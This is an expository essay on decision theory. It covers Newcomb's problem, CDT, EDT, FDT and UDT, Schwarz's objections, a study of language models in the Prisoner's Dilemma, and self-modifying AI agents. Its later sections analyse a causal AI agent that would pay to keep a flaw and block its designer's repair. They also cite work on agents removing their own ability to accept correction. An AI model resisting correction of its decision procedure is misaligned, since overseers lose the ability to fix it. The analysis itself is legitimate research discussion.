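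The game is also a small Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 2 or nothing. Taking only the opaque box corresponds to cooperating, taking both corresponds to defecting, and a full opaque box corresponds to a copy that cooperates. The four payoffs are again 2, 0, 3 and 1. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Lewis with showing in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent. In their version of the game, the payoffs are $1,000,000, nothing, $1,001,000 and $1,000, as in the standard Newcomb's problem.

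The break-even accuracy in both problems is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. It is 75% with prizes of 1 and 2, and 50.05% with the standard prizes. A rough resemblance between two agents can therefore be enough for the theories to disagree, provided that the large prize is much larger than the small one.

There is a second argument for taking both boxes besides dominance, and Kment traces it to Robert Nozick. If the agent learned what was in the opaque box, she would take both boxes whether it was full or empty. She knows this in advance, and it seems reasonable to follow the choice of a better-informed version of herself. Likewise, a program that learned what its copy had done would have reason to defect either way.

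### Setting the output instead of the action

Functional decision theory also uses intervention, but it recommends cooperation. Its graph of the copy game has an extra node for the output of the shared program, with an arrow to each player's action. Setting that node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1. For the opponent that matches 80% of the time, the graph also needs a random variable that determines whether the opponent matches the agent's choice or reverses it. The expected payoffs are then 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, the same as under conditioning.

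Somebody must work out which processes belong under the output node. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent that is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised.

Yudkowsky and Soares add the agent's observations to the three rules, each of which picks the action a with the highest expected value:

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

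CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(F(x) = a)).

V is the agent's utility, x is what it has observed, and F(x) is the output of its decision procedure when it observes x. FDT differs from conditioning in two ways, but neither affects the game between copies.

Unlike conditioning on the action, FDT ignores correlations that do not run through the decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent who may take either $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a minute chance of striking her brain and reversing her choice, in which case she needs a hospital check that costs $1,000. If she is already almost certain that she will take the $1, taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had hit her, and conditioning on that choice gives it an expected value of about −$900. She therefore takes the $1, confirming her expectation. An FDT agent takes the $100, as a causal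 agent does, because setting the output of her procedure to "$100" does not make a cosmic ray any more likely.

The theories also differ in how the agent uses its observation x. EDT and CDT both condition on x, while FDT uses x only to select which output to set. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 in the first box. Once the agent sees the million, conditioning and causal intervention both give $1,001,000 for taking everything and $1,000,000 for leaving the $1,000, so EDT and CDT agents take everything.

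An FDT agent asks what would follow if its procedure gave a certain output on seeing a full box. If the output is "leave the $1,000", a 99% accurate predictor almost always fills the box, and the expected payoff is $990,010. If the output is "take both", she almost always leaves it empty, and the expected payoff is $11,000. (Both figures assume that the agent takes both boxes when it sees an empty one.) The FDT agent therefore leaves behind $1,000 that it can see, even though the million is already in the other box. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this choice by comparing it to Parfit's hitchhiker, who also does well only if he would give up $1,000 after the danger has passed. They suspect that people judge the two cases differently because one story is about money on a table and the other is about a man dying in the desert.

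### "Why aren't you rich?"

People who take one box often ask people who take both to imagine 1,000 people of each kind facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Those who take one box end up far richer on average.

Causal theorists compare people whose opaque boxes had the same contents.

| Group | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | $1,000,000 (990 people) | $1,001,000 (10 people) |
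| Opaque box empty | $0 (10 people) | $1,000 (990 people) |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each of the first two rows. People who take one box average more only because more of them started with a full box, and their choice did not cause that. So the causal theorist answers the question by saying that she never had the chance to be rich.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. A predictor might give a fortune to everyone who always picks the alphabetically first option, but that would not make the rule sensible. They argue, however, that Newcomb's predictor rewards an act rather than a theory. They add that CDT itself treats a predictor differently from a lesion. Before the prediction, an agent who follows CDT would gladly commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box, but she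 would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would not protect her from cancer.

They also deny that dominance reasoning is neutral between the theories. Defecting against a copy is better in every case if the cases are "the copy cooperates" and "the copy defects". If the fact that the copies match is held fixed instead, cooperating is better, by 2 to 1. Saying that one act dominates another therefore requires first choosing which facts to hold fixed, and the theories differ on that choice. Sorting people into rows by the contents of their boxes, as in the table above, likewise assumes that an agent should hold those contents fixed.

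### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, and he later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His main example is a person who faces ruin if a secret comes out and can prevent this with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz finds this insane because she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not among her options.

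Yudkowsky and Soares accept the uncomfortable consequence in a similar case. A blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent who would pay loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses $1,000,000 when the blackmailer wrongly expects payment, so refusing is the better policy if she makes that mistake less than once in 1,000 times. FDT then recommends refusing even to an agent who has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made the mistake, so that agent loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

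Schwarz concedes that he cannot prove his verdict from premises the other side would accept, and turns instead to the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do better, and among people who can see the million, those who take both boxes do better. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes the threats they never receive and the boxes a predictor fills because of how they would choose. Schwarz says an engineer would make this comparison when choosing a decision rule for an agent's whole lifetime. He allows that purely selfish agents might do better with FDT by that measure, but he does not think this makes FDT's advice rational. A designer of AI systems is in the engineer's position, so this concession may matter more to her than the objection.

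FDT can also do badly over a lifetime. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", he would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, even though his choice can't affect whether he was born. An agent following causal decision theory would stay childless and be happier. One commenter objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. Schwarz answered that he meant the correlation between father and son to be imperfect, so the line could start with somebody who chose differently. FDT gives the worse result here because it evaluates each option as if every instance of the procedure, including past ones, chose it, which is also why two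 copies following FDT cooperate.

A more technical objection is that FDT may not provide an outcome model at all. Elga required only that an outcome model set the probability of *a* to 1 on the supposition that the agent does *a*. In the blackmail case, setting the procedure's output to "refuse" leads mostly to worlds in which no threat arrives and the agent has nothing to refuse, so the act FDT is evaluating usually does not happen in the worlds it uses to evaluate it. Schwarz therefore advises Yudkowsky and Soares to describe their theory as evaluating the supposition that FDT gives a certain output, rather than as a view about what would happen if the agent acted. The problem does not arise in the game between copies, where both programs act whatever the output is.

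### Changing the goal instead

Schwarz would get cooperation by changing what the agents want. Suppose each copy values the other's payoff as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each copy, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 3. The causal values become 3 + p for cooperating and 2 + p for defecting, so a causal agent cooperates whatever p is. Similarly, an agent with enough pride would rather suffer exposure than give in to a blackmailer. Schwarz says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

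The caring agent also cooperates with a stranger who is certain to defect, and gets no points itself. An FDT agent avoids this by defecting if the stranger's choice is unrelated to the agent's own decision procedure. But a designer who chooses the caring agent does not have to specify which other systems count as copies.

### What would count as a fair test

Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and fines anyone who acts as the copy does. The fine depends only on what people do, yet the FDT agent always pays it, while other agents may avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare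 the FDT agent with a causal agent facing the same fine based on a copy of itself, but they have no general rule for translating problems this way.

Schwarz thinks the whole dispute is over what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on a box's contents, which the agent cannot control. FDT does best in fair problems only if "depends" has roughly the meaning FDT gives it. A designer can still prefer one measure because it suits her purpose, but the results will not persuade anyone who rejects that measure.

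### Acts that the past has already settled

Kment proposes combining conditioning with the causal model. On this view, the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether facts outside the agent's control determine what she does. Suppose an agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and is 99% confident in the forecast. If she is certain that the past and the laws of nature leave her choice open, taking one box is worth $500,000 to her and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is certain that they determine her choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

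The difference arises because Kment evaluates each option on the assumption that the facts outside the agent's control allow it. If those facts determine what she does, they allow only the act she will perform. Assuming that they allow her to take one box then means assuming that she will take it, which is evidence about the forecast.

Critics object that the values jump suddenly. Suppose the agent is certain that the past gives one of her options a 99.99% chance but doesn't determine which one she takes. The values are still $500,000 and $501,000, and they change only when 99.99% becomes certainty. Kment replies that her beliefs about the box, on the assumption that a given option is possible, also change abruptly at that point, so we should expect the values to change too.

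In practice, the jump matters less than it seems to, because few people are certain either way. If the agent in this example thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, taking one box comes out better on Kment's formula once she thinks there is about a 0.2% chance that the past settled her act. For a deterministic program, the code and the input settle the act before the program starts to deliberate. A program that knew this about itself would cooperate with its copy.

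In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) instead bases the choice on how the predictor works. A realistic predictor might examine people, study their histories and use statistical patterns in their choices. She would not be near-perfect, but she could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to imply different choices. Neal stipulates that participants have ample time to think after she has filled the boxes, and that nothing they know about their own thoughts changes their estimate of her accuracy. The second condition rules out Eells's tickle defence. Neal argues that in these circumstances it is rational to take both boxes.

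Neal argues that almost perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as functionalists about the mind would expect, the participant cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. A simulated participant's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT now recommends taking only one box. Suppose the participant assigns probability s to being the simulation and wants the original to get the money in either case. Taking one box gains s × $1,000,000 through the forecast and costs (1 − s) × $1,000, so it is better whenever s is above about 0.1%. Neal also shows that choosing at random may be best if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

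Simulating a human in this way is beyond present technology, but anyone who has a program's code can run it. An AI system that suspected it was running inside someone's forecast could therefore take one box and still follow CDT. The same suspicion would not make it cooperate with a copy, because whichever player it is, its act does not affect what the other player does, and defecting adds 1 to its own payoff. Neal also recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

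### Telling language models that they are alike

Many AI agents now run on the same few language models, so they may well meet opponents that reason as they do. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and others released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems to probe language models' decision-theoretic inclinations. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits this earlier work with first finding that more capable models tend to favour EDT more, and reports that Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Such answers show which theory a model endorses when asked, but the model might choose differently when playing a game.

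In an August 2026 study, Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 and told them to maximise their own points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. An earlier prompt had used only the phrase "you are X% similar to your opponent", which the models interpreted in incompatible ways. The final prompt defined similarity as how alike the two agents reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. The researchers collected ten samples of each decision, so small differences between conditions mean little.

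When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which mixed its choices at every level of similarity. Six models cooperated more as the similarity score rose: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They always defected at 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

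The models' written reasoning contains both main calculations from the philosophical dispute. At 80% similarity, one Claude Haiku 4.5 sample compared expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, as conditioning prescribes, and cooperated. Another sample of the same model at the same score noted that defecting was dominant for both players and defected. A single model can therefore evaluate its actions differently on different runs, so it may be wrong to assume it has one stable outcome model.

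A similarity score also does not specify what the opponent does when it does not follow the agent. If it does the opposite, cooperating is better when the score is above 75%. The models more often assumed that it would make its own rational choice, which is to defect. In that case, with a score of s, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. Kundu and colleagues use this second threshold in their mathematical model of the behaviour. With more reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash came to follow it closely, defecting below 50% and cooperating above. When the researchers added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the opponent cooperated, the threshold in their mathematical model fell to 20%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma also began to cooperate at much lower scores. This suggests that these models were calculating with the payoffs and not merely reacting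 to friendly wording.

Kundu and colleagues also had another language model classify the reasons given in the reasoning traces. Maximising one's own payoff was a prominent reason throughout, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of traces. This counts against the idea that the models cooperated because they cared about their opponents, as Schwarz's agents would, although a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

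Other results fit poorly with careful conditional reasoning. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In a further experiment, the models were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, so it carried no information about the opponent's strategy. Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. The models' choices also depended on wording. When the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference, and Claude always defected.

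A model could lose by trusting a high similarity score. When models judged one another's answers and explanations on four benchmarks, they gave similarity scores of between 62% and 99%. These comparisons included GPT 5.4 mini, which defects at every score, so a model that cooperated with it because of a high score would get 0. The choice should depend on the probability that the two decisions match in this game, and agreement on personality tests or moral dilemmas may be poor evidence of that.

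Cooperation in this game cannot show whether a model reasons as EDT or FDT prescribes, because both theories assign the same values to the options. A causal agent that cares about its opponent would also cooperate. Newcomb's problem would help identify the caring agent, which still takes both boxes. The researcher's letter about a scandal would separate an EDT agent, which pays, from an FDT agent, which refuses. But all these problems are famous, and a language model may have learned the recommended answers from published discussions. A better test would use unfamiliar problems with the same structure and check whether the model's choices change when the probabilities and payoffs do.

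## An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure

A capable AI system might find and repair flaws in its own outcome model without help, but Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent would leave part of the flaw in place. Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to improve how it makes decisions, and choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, so the causal agent does rewrite itself. In one case, though, it would pay $49 million to keep the remaining flaw. A designer's choice of starting theory therefore still matters, because agents that start with different theories won't all rewrite themselves to use the same good one.

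### Before and after copying

Their first example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. It has four steps:

1. The agent may modify itself.
2. Somebody copies it.
3. Each of the two agents may modify itself.
4. The two play the game once.

At step 1, a causal agent predicts that if it stays as it is, it and its copy will both defect and get 1 each. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copying will duplicate the rewritten program, and both will get 2. The rewriting causes the better result, so the agent rewrites itself.

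Suppose the agent did not rewrite itself at step 1. By step 3 the other agent already exists, so changing one agent's code does not change the other's. Defecting therefore looks better by 1 whatever the other does, and the agent declines the change it would have made at step 1. Its copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1.

The agent seeks its own highest payoff at both steps, but its outcome model has changed. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences and outcome model together its optimisation target. A causal agent's target changes over time because what the agent holds fixed depends on when it intervenes. At any moment, the agent has a reason to prevent further change by binding its later self. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would choose to keep following it. CDT is unstable for any agent that expects others to copy or predict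 it.

Arbital illustrates the instability with a hired gunman. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem arrives, a causal agent would pay $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. If it then unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100, it pays and takes both boxes. The predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent finishes with $800 instead of the $1,000 it would have had if it had hired nobody.

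Arif Ahmed has made a similar argument against causal theorists, who take both boxes on the principle that nobody should choose an act they know to be worse for them than some identifiable alternative. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports applying it to sequences of acts. The gunman case doesn't quite violate the extended principle, because the agent did not know about the second offer when it accepted the first.

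The copying example has two weak points. One is the claim that the agent's preferences stay the same. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, later listed indexical values among its unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. These are values that refer to the agent itself, such as "my own payoff". Before the copying, "my payoff" could cover what both successors will get, but afterwards each copy uses it to mean only its own payoff. If each copy still valued both payoffs equally, it would cooperate at step 3 even as a causal reasoner. Part of the conflict may therefore come from a shift in what "my" refers to. The blackmail cases below avoid this difficulty because only one system's money is at stake.

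The other weak point is the assumption that the two agents cannot inspect each other. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a blog post, points out that a causal agent can adopt the rule "cooperate if the other player's code is the same as mine, and otherwise defect". Suppose both agents could adopt this rule at step 3 and read each other's code before playing. If the other agent adopts it with probability p, adopting it is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, while continuing to defect is worth 1. A causal agent would adopt the rule, because its code now causally affects what the other program does.

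### What a causal agent turns into

Soares and Fallenstein work out what an agent should do if CDT tells it to stop using CDT. At time t, it should turn itself into an agent that always does what would have been best according to a causal model drawn up at t. Logical decision theorists call the result "Son-of-CDT".

In Arbital's example, a causal agent rewrites its own code at 7 a.m. and faces Newcomb's problem later that morning. If the predictor scans the agent at 8 a.m., the new code will affect the prediction, so the agent writes code that takes one box.

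Now suppose the predictor scanned the agent at 6 a.m. Nothing the agent writes at 7 can affect that scan, so the agent treats the contents of the box as fixed and writes code that takes both boxes. But the predictor can still work out from the scan how the agent will rewrite itself and what the new code will do, so she usually leaves the box empty. The rewritten agent also cooperates with a clone made after 7 but defects against one made before, because nothing written at 7 can affect the earlier clone. It defects even though the earlier clone has rewritten itself in exactly the same way.

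The dividing line is causal, so timing is only a rough guide. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the new agent as one that acts as if it controls things logically correlated with its choice, provided they are causally downstream of its own creation. It would not act as if it controls a forecast that somebody makes next year from a copy saved last year, because the copy was saved before the new agent was created. Any agents that the new agent builds will have the same dividing line, even after further rounds of self-improvement.

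*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an extreme case in a footnote. If a predictor relies on a person's DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes at every point after she is born, so any commitment she makes comes too late. A program's original code plays the same role as the DNA.

### Blackmail and choice by policy

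Soares and Fallenstein show how an adversary could exploit a causal agent in a case they call counterfactual blackmail. An honest researcher again has the code of a wealthy AI system and can predict it perfectly. She has also written a virus that would crash the stock market and cost her and the system at least $150 million each. After she deploys it, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by sending her $100 million in that time. She is very risk-averse and deploys the virus only if she is quite sure the system will pay. Unlike the evidential blackmailer, who wrote letters about a scandal she had no part in, this researcher threatens harm that she would cause herself.

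Once the virus is in place, paying costs the system $100 million and refusing costs it $150 million, so a causal agent pays. An evidential agent that conditions on the virus makes the same comparison and also pays, at least if the researcher's predictions are slightly imperfect. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. She would not deploy it against a system that refuses to pay, because it would then cost her $150 million.

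People who think about this case often ask which kind of system it would be better to build, which is a comparison of policies. Before the researcher has done anything, the policy "pay if the virus appears" is worth −$100 million and the policy "refuse if the virus appears" is worth $0. An agent that chooses by policy picks the second and follows it if it ever sees the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for selecting policies. An agent that selects policies can imitate one that updates on what it sees, since one available policy is to do whatever looks best after each observation, but the reverse is not always possible. They describe the agent that selects policies as acting as if it could not tell whether it really sees the virus or exists only in the researcher's forecast of what it would do on seeing it.

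A causal agent would accept this reasoning if it got the chance in time. Suppose it learns that the researcher is about to steal its current code. If it commits now to refusing, she will predict that it would refuse and won't release the virus, which saves $100 million. In this case the agent can still correct itself, because it changes its policy before the theft.

### Blackmail with the original code

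In retro blackmail, the researcher instead holds a copy of the system's original code. The system has an opportunity to modify itself after she obtains the copy and before she decides whether to deploy the virus. She knows about this opportunity and allows for it in her forecast. The good outcome is still possible, because if the original program would use the opportunity to commit itself to refusing, she can deduce this from her copy and will not deploy the virus.

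A causal agent does not take the opportunity, because it regards the researcher's copy as a separate object whose behaviour it does not affect. Let q be the probability that her copy leads her to forecast payment, and so to deploy the virus.

commit to refusing: −$150 million × q

stay as it is: −$100 million × q

Keeping its current decision procedure costs the system less whenever q is above zero. The program in the researcher's analysis does the same calculation, so she correctly predicts that the system will keep its procedure and pay.

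If the agent is certain that the copy will decline the repair, then q is 1, and accepting looks like a loss of $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent would then even pay $49 million to prevent the repair. After also paying the researcher, it would have lost $149 million, which it calculates is $1 million better than accepting the repair and suffering the crash.

An agent that has already rewritten itself along causal lines also pays, because its dividing line is the moment it first rewrote itself, and its original code existed before then. Offering the repair long before any theft does not help either, since even on its first day of operation the agent would regard the behaviour of its original code as outside its control.

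Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable in a similar way, though it fails in different cases. In retro blackmail, an evidential agent would accept the repair, because accepting is good evidence that the program in the researcher's analysis accepts too. But if someone offered to make it refuse after it had received the letter about the scandal, it would decline, because becoming a refuser then would be evidence that the scandal was real.

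### Updateless decision theory

Choosing by policy does not solve retro blackmail on its own. An agent could compare whole policies and still evaluate each one by causal intervention, treating the researcher's copy as fixed. Updateless decision theory therefore adds the idea behind FDT, that the agent sets the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. In symbols, it finds the policy π with the largest value of

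Σ P(o | do(F = π)) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

and on observing x it does what π assigns to x. In retro blackmail, setting the output to "refuse" changes what the researcher finds when she analyses the original code, so she does not deploy the virus.

| Agent | Counterfactual blackmail | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, unmodified | Pays $100 million | Pays $100 million |
| CDT after rewriting itself before the theft | Loses nothing | Pays $100 million |
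| Choice by policy with causal intervention | Loses nothing | Pays $100 million |
| UDT | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first stated the theory, from the standpoint of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output Y. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S. The algorithm looks for every place where that program calls S on input X, or runs something logically equivalent, and works out how the whole program would run for each possible Y. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It does not delete the possibilities that X rules out and rescale the rest, as ordinary Bayesian updating would require.

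Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000 provided she predicts that it would have paid on heads. In Dai's program the agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays on heads ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. Dai's agent pays even after seeing the coin land heads, when it can no longer win the $10,000. Paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

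Dai left two large gaps in the design. The agent needs a way to evaluate logical counterfactuals, and Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would do this. The agent's designers must also translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about how programs run. Soares and Fallenstein tried to fill the first gap with graphs and formal proofs, but neither attempt satisfied them.

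### What the argument assumes about predictors

In retro blackmail, refusing to pay can be the better policy even if the researcher's predictions are imperfect. Suppose she predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability r. A payer then loses an average of $100 million × r, and a refuser loses $150 million × (1 − r), so refusing is better if r exceeds 60%. Even without her aversion to risk, the researcher would need to be at least 60% confident of payment to deploy the virus, because she gains $100 million if the system pays and loses $150 million if it refuses.

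She does need the original code and the skill to work out how it will later modify itself. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* doubts that agents often meet problems on which causal and logical theories disagree, and it finds no clear evidence that agents who follow logical theories will outcompete causal ones. It argues that a causal agent could match any apparent advantage by committing in advance to the same behaviour. This reply covers forecasts that begin after the commitment, but not retro blackmail, in which the causal agent has the chance to commit and declines. Humans have little to fear from retro blackmail because nobody holds a readable copy of their original minds, but a software company normally keeps old versions of its programs, and a thief could copy them.

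Neal's point about simulations gives a causal agent another reason to accept the repair. Suppose the agent cares about the real system's money and assigns probability s to existing only inside the researcher's simulation. If it is in the simulation, accepting the repair prevents the virus and saves the real system at least $100 million. If it is the real system, accepting costs at most $50 million. It should therefore accept whenever s is above one third.

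Cooper and colleagues show that this method extends to a wide class of problems, in which an agent with suitable beliefs about which instance it is can follow CDT and still carry out the policy it would have chosen in advance. Their results require the other party's behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's probability of each act. They do not cover a researcher who deploys the virus if and only if her confidence of payment reaches a threshold, because her behaviour jumps at that point.

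In some settings, a causal agent gains nothing by adopting UDT. Dai's list of unsolved problems includes a population of mostly UDT agents with a few causal agents that nobody can identify. The agents play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in random pairs. With the payoffs used above (3 for defecting against a cooperator) and 90% UDT agents, a UDT agent expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if UDT agents cooperate and 1 if they defect, so it cooperates. A causal agent defects and averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Dai does not say what follows from this, but it at least counts against the idea that every causal agent would want to convert if it understood the alternatives.

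### Refusing after the threat arrives

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that an agent who already faces a blackmailer can no longer choose to avoid blackmail. The objection applies here because, even if the researcher is 99% accurate, one refuser in a hundred finds the virus on the market and gives up $50 million by keeping to its policy. Defenders of UDT accept this loss because the same policy keeps the virus off the market in the other 99 cases. Schwarz also warns that which kind of agent does better depends on the environment. If somebody punished agents for using FDT and offered causal agents better options, an engineer would be wise to build a causal agent.

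His alternative, a causal agent too proud to give in, also works in retro blackmail, but only if the pride is in the original code, where the researcher can read it. A causal agent without that pride would decline it if offered it after the theft, for the same reason it declines to commit to refusing.

Some philosophers hold that bad outcomes don't count against a decision theory when they happen only because agents cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way in 2004. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that the defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. Retro blackmail gives another reason not to rely on the defence, because the system is free to bind itself and CDT recommends against doing so.

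### Which beliefs to choose policies from

An updateless agent evaluates its policies by its prior, the beliefs it held before its observations, so its choices depend heavily on that prior. If a fraction m of blackmailers are indiscriminate, meaning that they deploy the virus whatever they forecast, an agent that pays loses $100 million to every blackmailer, while one that refuses loses $150 million to each indiscriminate blackmailer and nothing to the rest. Refusing is therefore better if m is below two thirds. An agent whose prior puts m at 10% will refuse, and if it later lives among indiscriminate blackmailers, it will keep refusing, losing $50 million more each time than if it had paid. Counting the attacks will not change its policy, because it does not use its observations to revise the prior.

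*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* illustrates the difficulty with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. The predictor comes back every week, explains that she is still using the first week's coin toss, and asks for money again. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so the calculation is the same and the agent pays again. At $100 a visit, it would pay $5,200 in a year over a coin that it has known since the first week landed heads. This is not a mistake by the standards of its prior, because the agent would have collected a fortune if the coin had landed tails. The payments are much harder to defend if the prior was formed carelessly.

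Under the open-minded variant, the agent follows the commitments that a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted to make. It can consider possibilities missing from its prior while still ignoring information that would only weaken its bargaining position. This requires someone to distinguish the two kinds of information, which is difficult because a new fact about blackmailers could easily be both.

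### The risk of committing too early

The researcher can also adopt a policy. Suppose every system would refuse a blackmailer who relies on forecasts. She might then commit to deploying the virus whatever she forecasts, hoping that systems will give in once they learn she cannot be deterred. If she expects 70% of them to do so, her expected gain is 0.7 × $100 million − 0.3 × $150 million = $25 million, and the commitment looks worthwhile. A system that expects only half of all researchers to make this commitment will commit to refusing. Both choices are sensible given each side's priors, but when the two meet, each loses $150 million.

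This is a commitment race. Each side wants to fix its demand before it learns the other's, since a party who waits may have to give way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that updatelessness does not remove the incentive to commit first. Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are in effect playing Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The agents also may not start from the same prior. Open-mindedness would help an agent that had failed to think of a fair compromise, but not one that had thought of it and expected to gain more by holding out.

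Arbital suggests that agents following logical decision theories might all settle on ignoring blackmail. That would require a definition of blackmail that nobody can get around. Otherwise, an agent could rewrite its goals so that it sincerely enjoyed releasing viruses, then present its demand as fair compensation for stopping. Arbital treats the problem as open.

### A flaw that the agent protects

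Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a self-modifying system will get better at hitting its current optimisation target but will not replace it. Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers a learner that can alter its own learning method and accepts changes that look useful on limited evidence. It proves that standard guarantees that a learner will generalise from its data still hold if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models it could reach by such changes. Capacity is roughly the variety of patterns that a set of models can fit. Without such a limit, a series of changes that each seem reasonable can leave the agent unable to learn reliably from a finite number of corrections.

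*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to human oversight. Feedback works only while an agent can still represent a correction, give it weight and generalise from it, and an agent that optimises for its current goals may remove those abilities from itself. The causal agent in retro blackmail still has these abilities. It understands the proposed repair and calculates that accepting it would cost up to $50 million.

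Even if the agent's designer shared its goals exactly and followed CDT herself, she would still want the repair. She writes the original code before anybody can steal it, so her choice causally affects the researcher's forecast, and by causal reasoning she should build a system that refuses. If she notices the flaw only after the system is running, the agent has a financial reason to keep her from fixing it. By then the repair may also come too late to help, because it deters the researcher only if the researcher foresaw it when analysing the original code.

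## A program that can prove what it will do

To follow updateless decision theory, an agent must work out what would happen if its own code gave an output that it never gives. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that this is hard even without a predictor, a copy or a blackmailer. In its main example, the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money and knows its own source code may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It should obviously take the $10.

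A deterministic program will take only one of the notes, and if it knows its own code it may be able to work out which. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. To value the $10 by conditioning, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the $10, which is zero:

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0.

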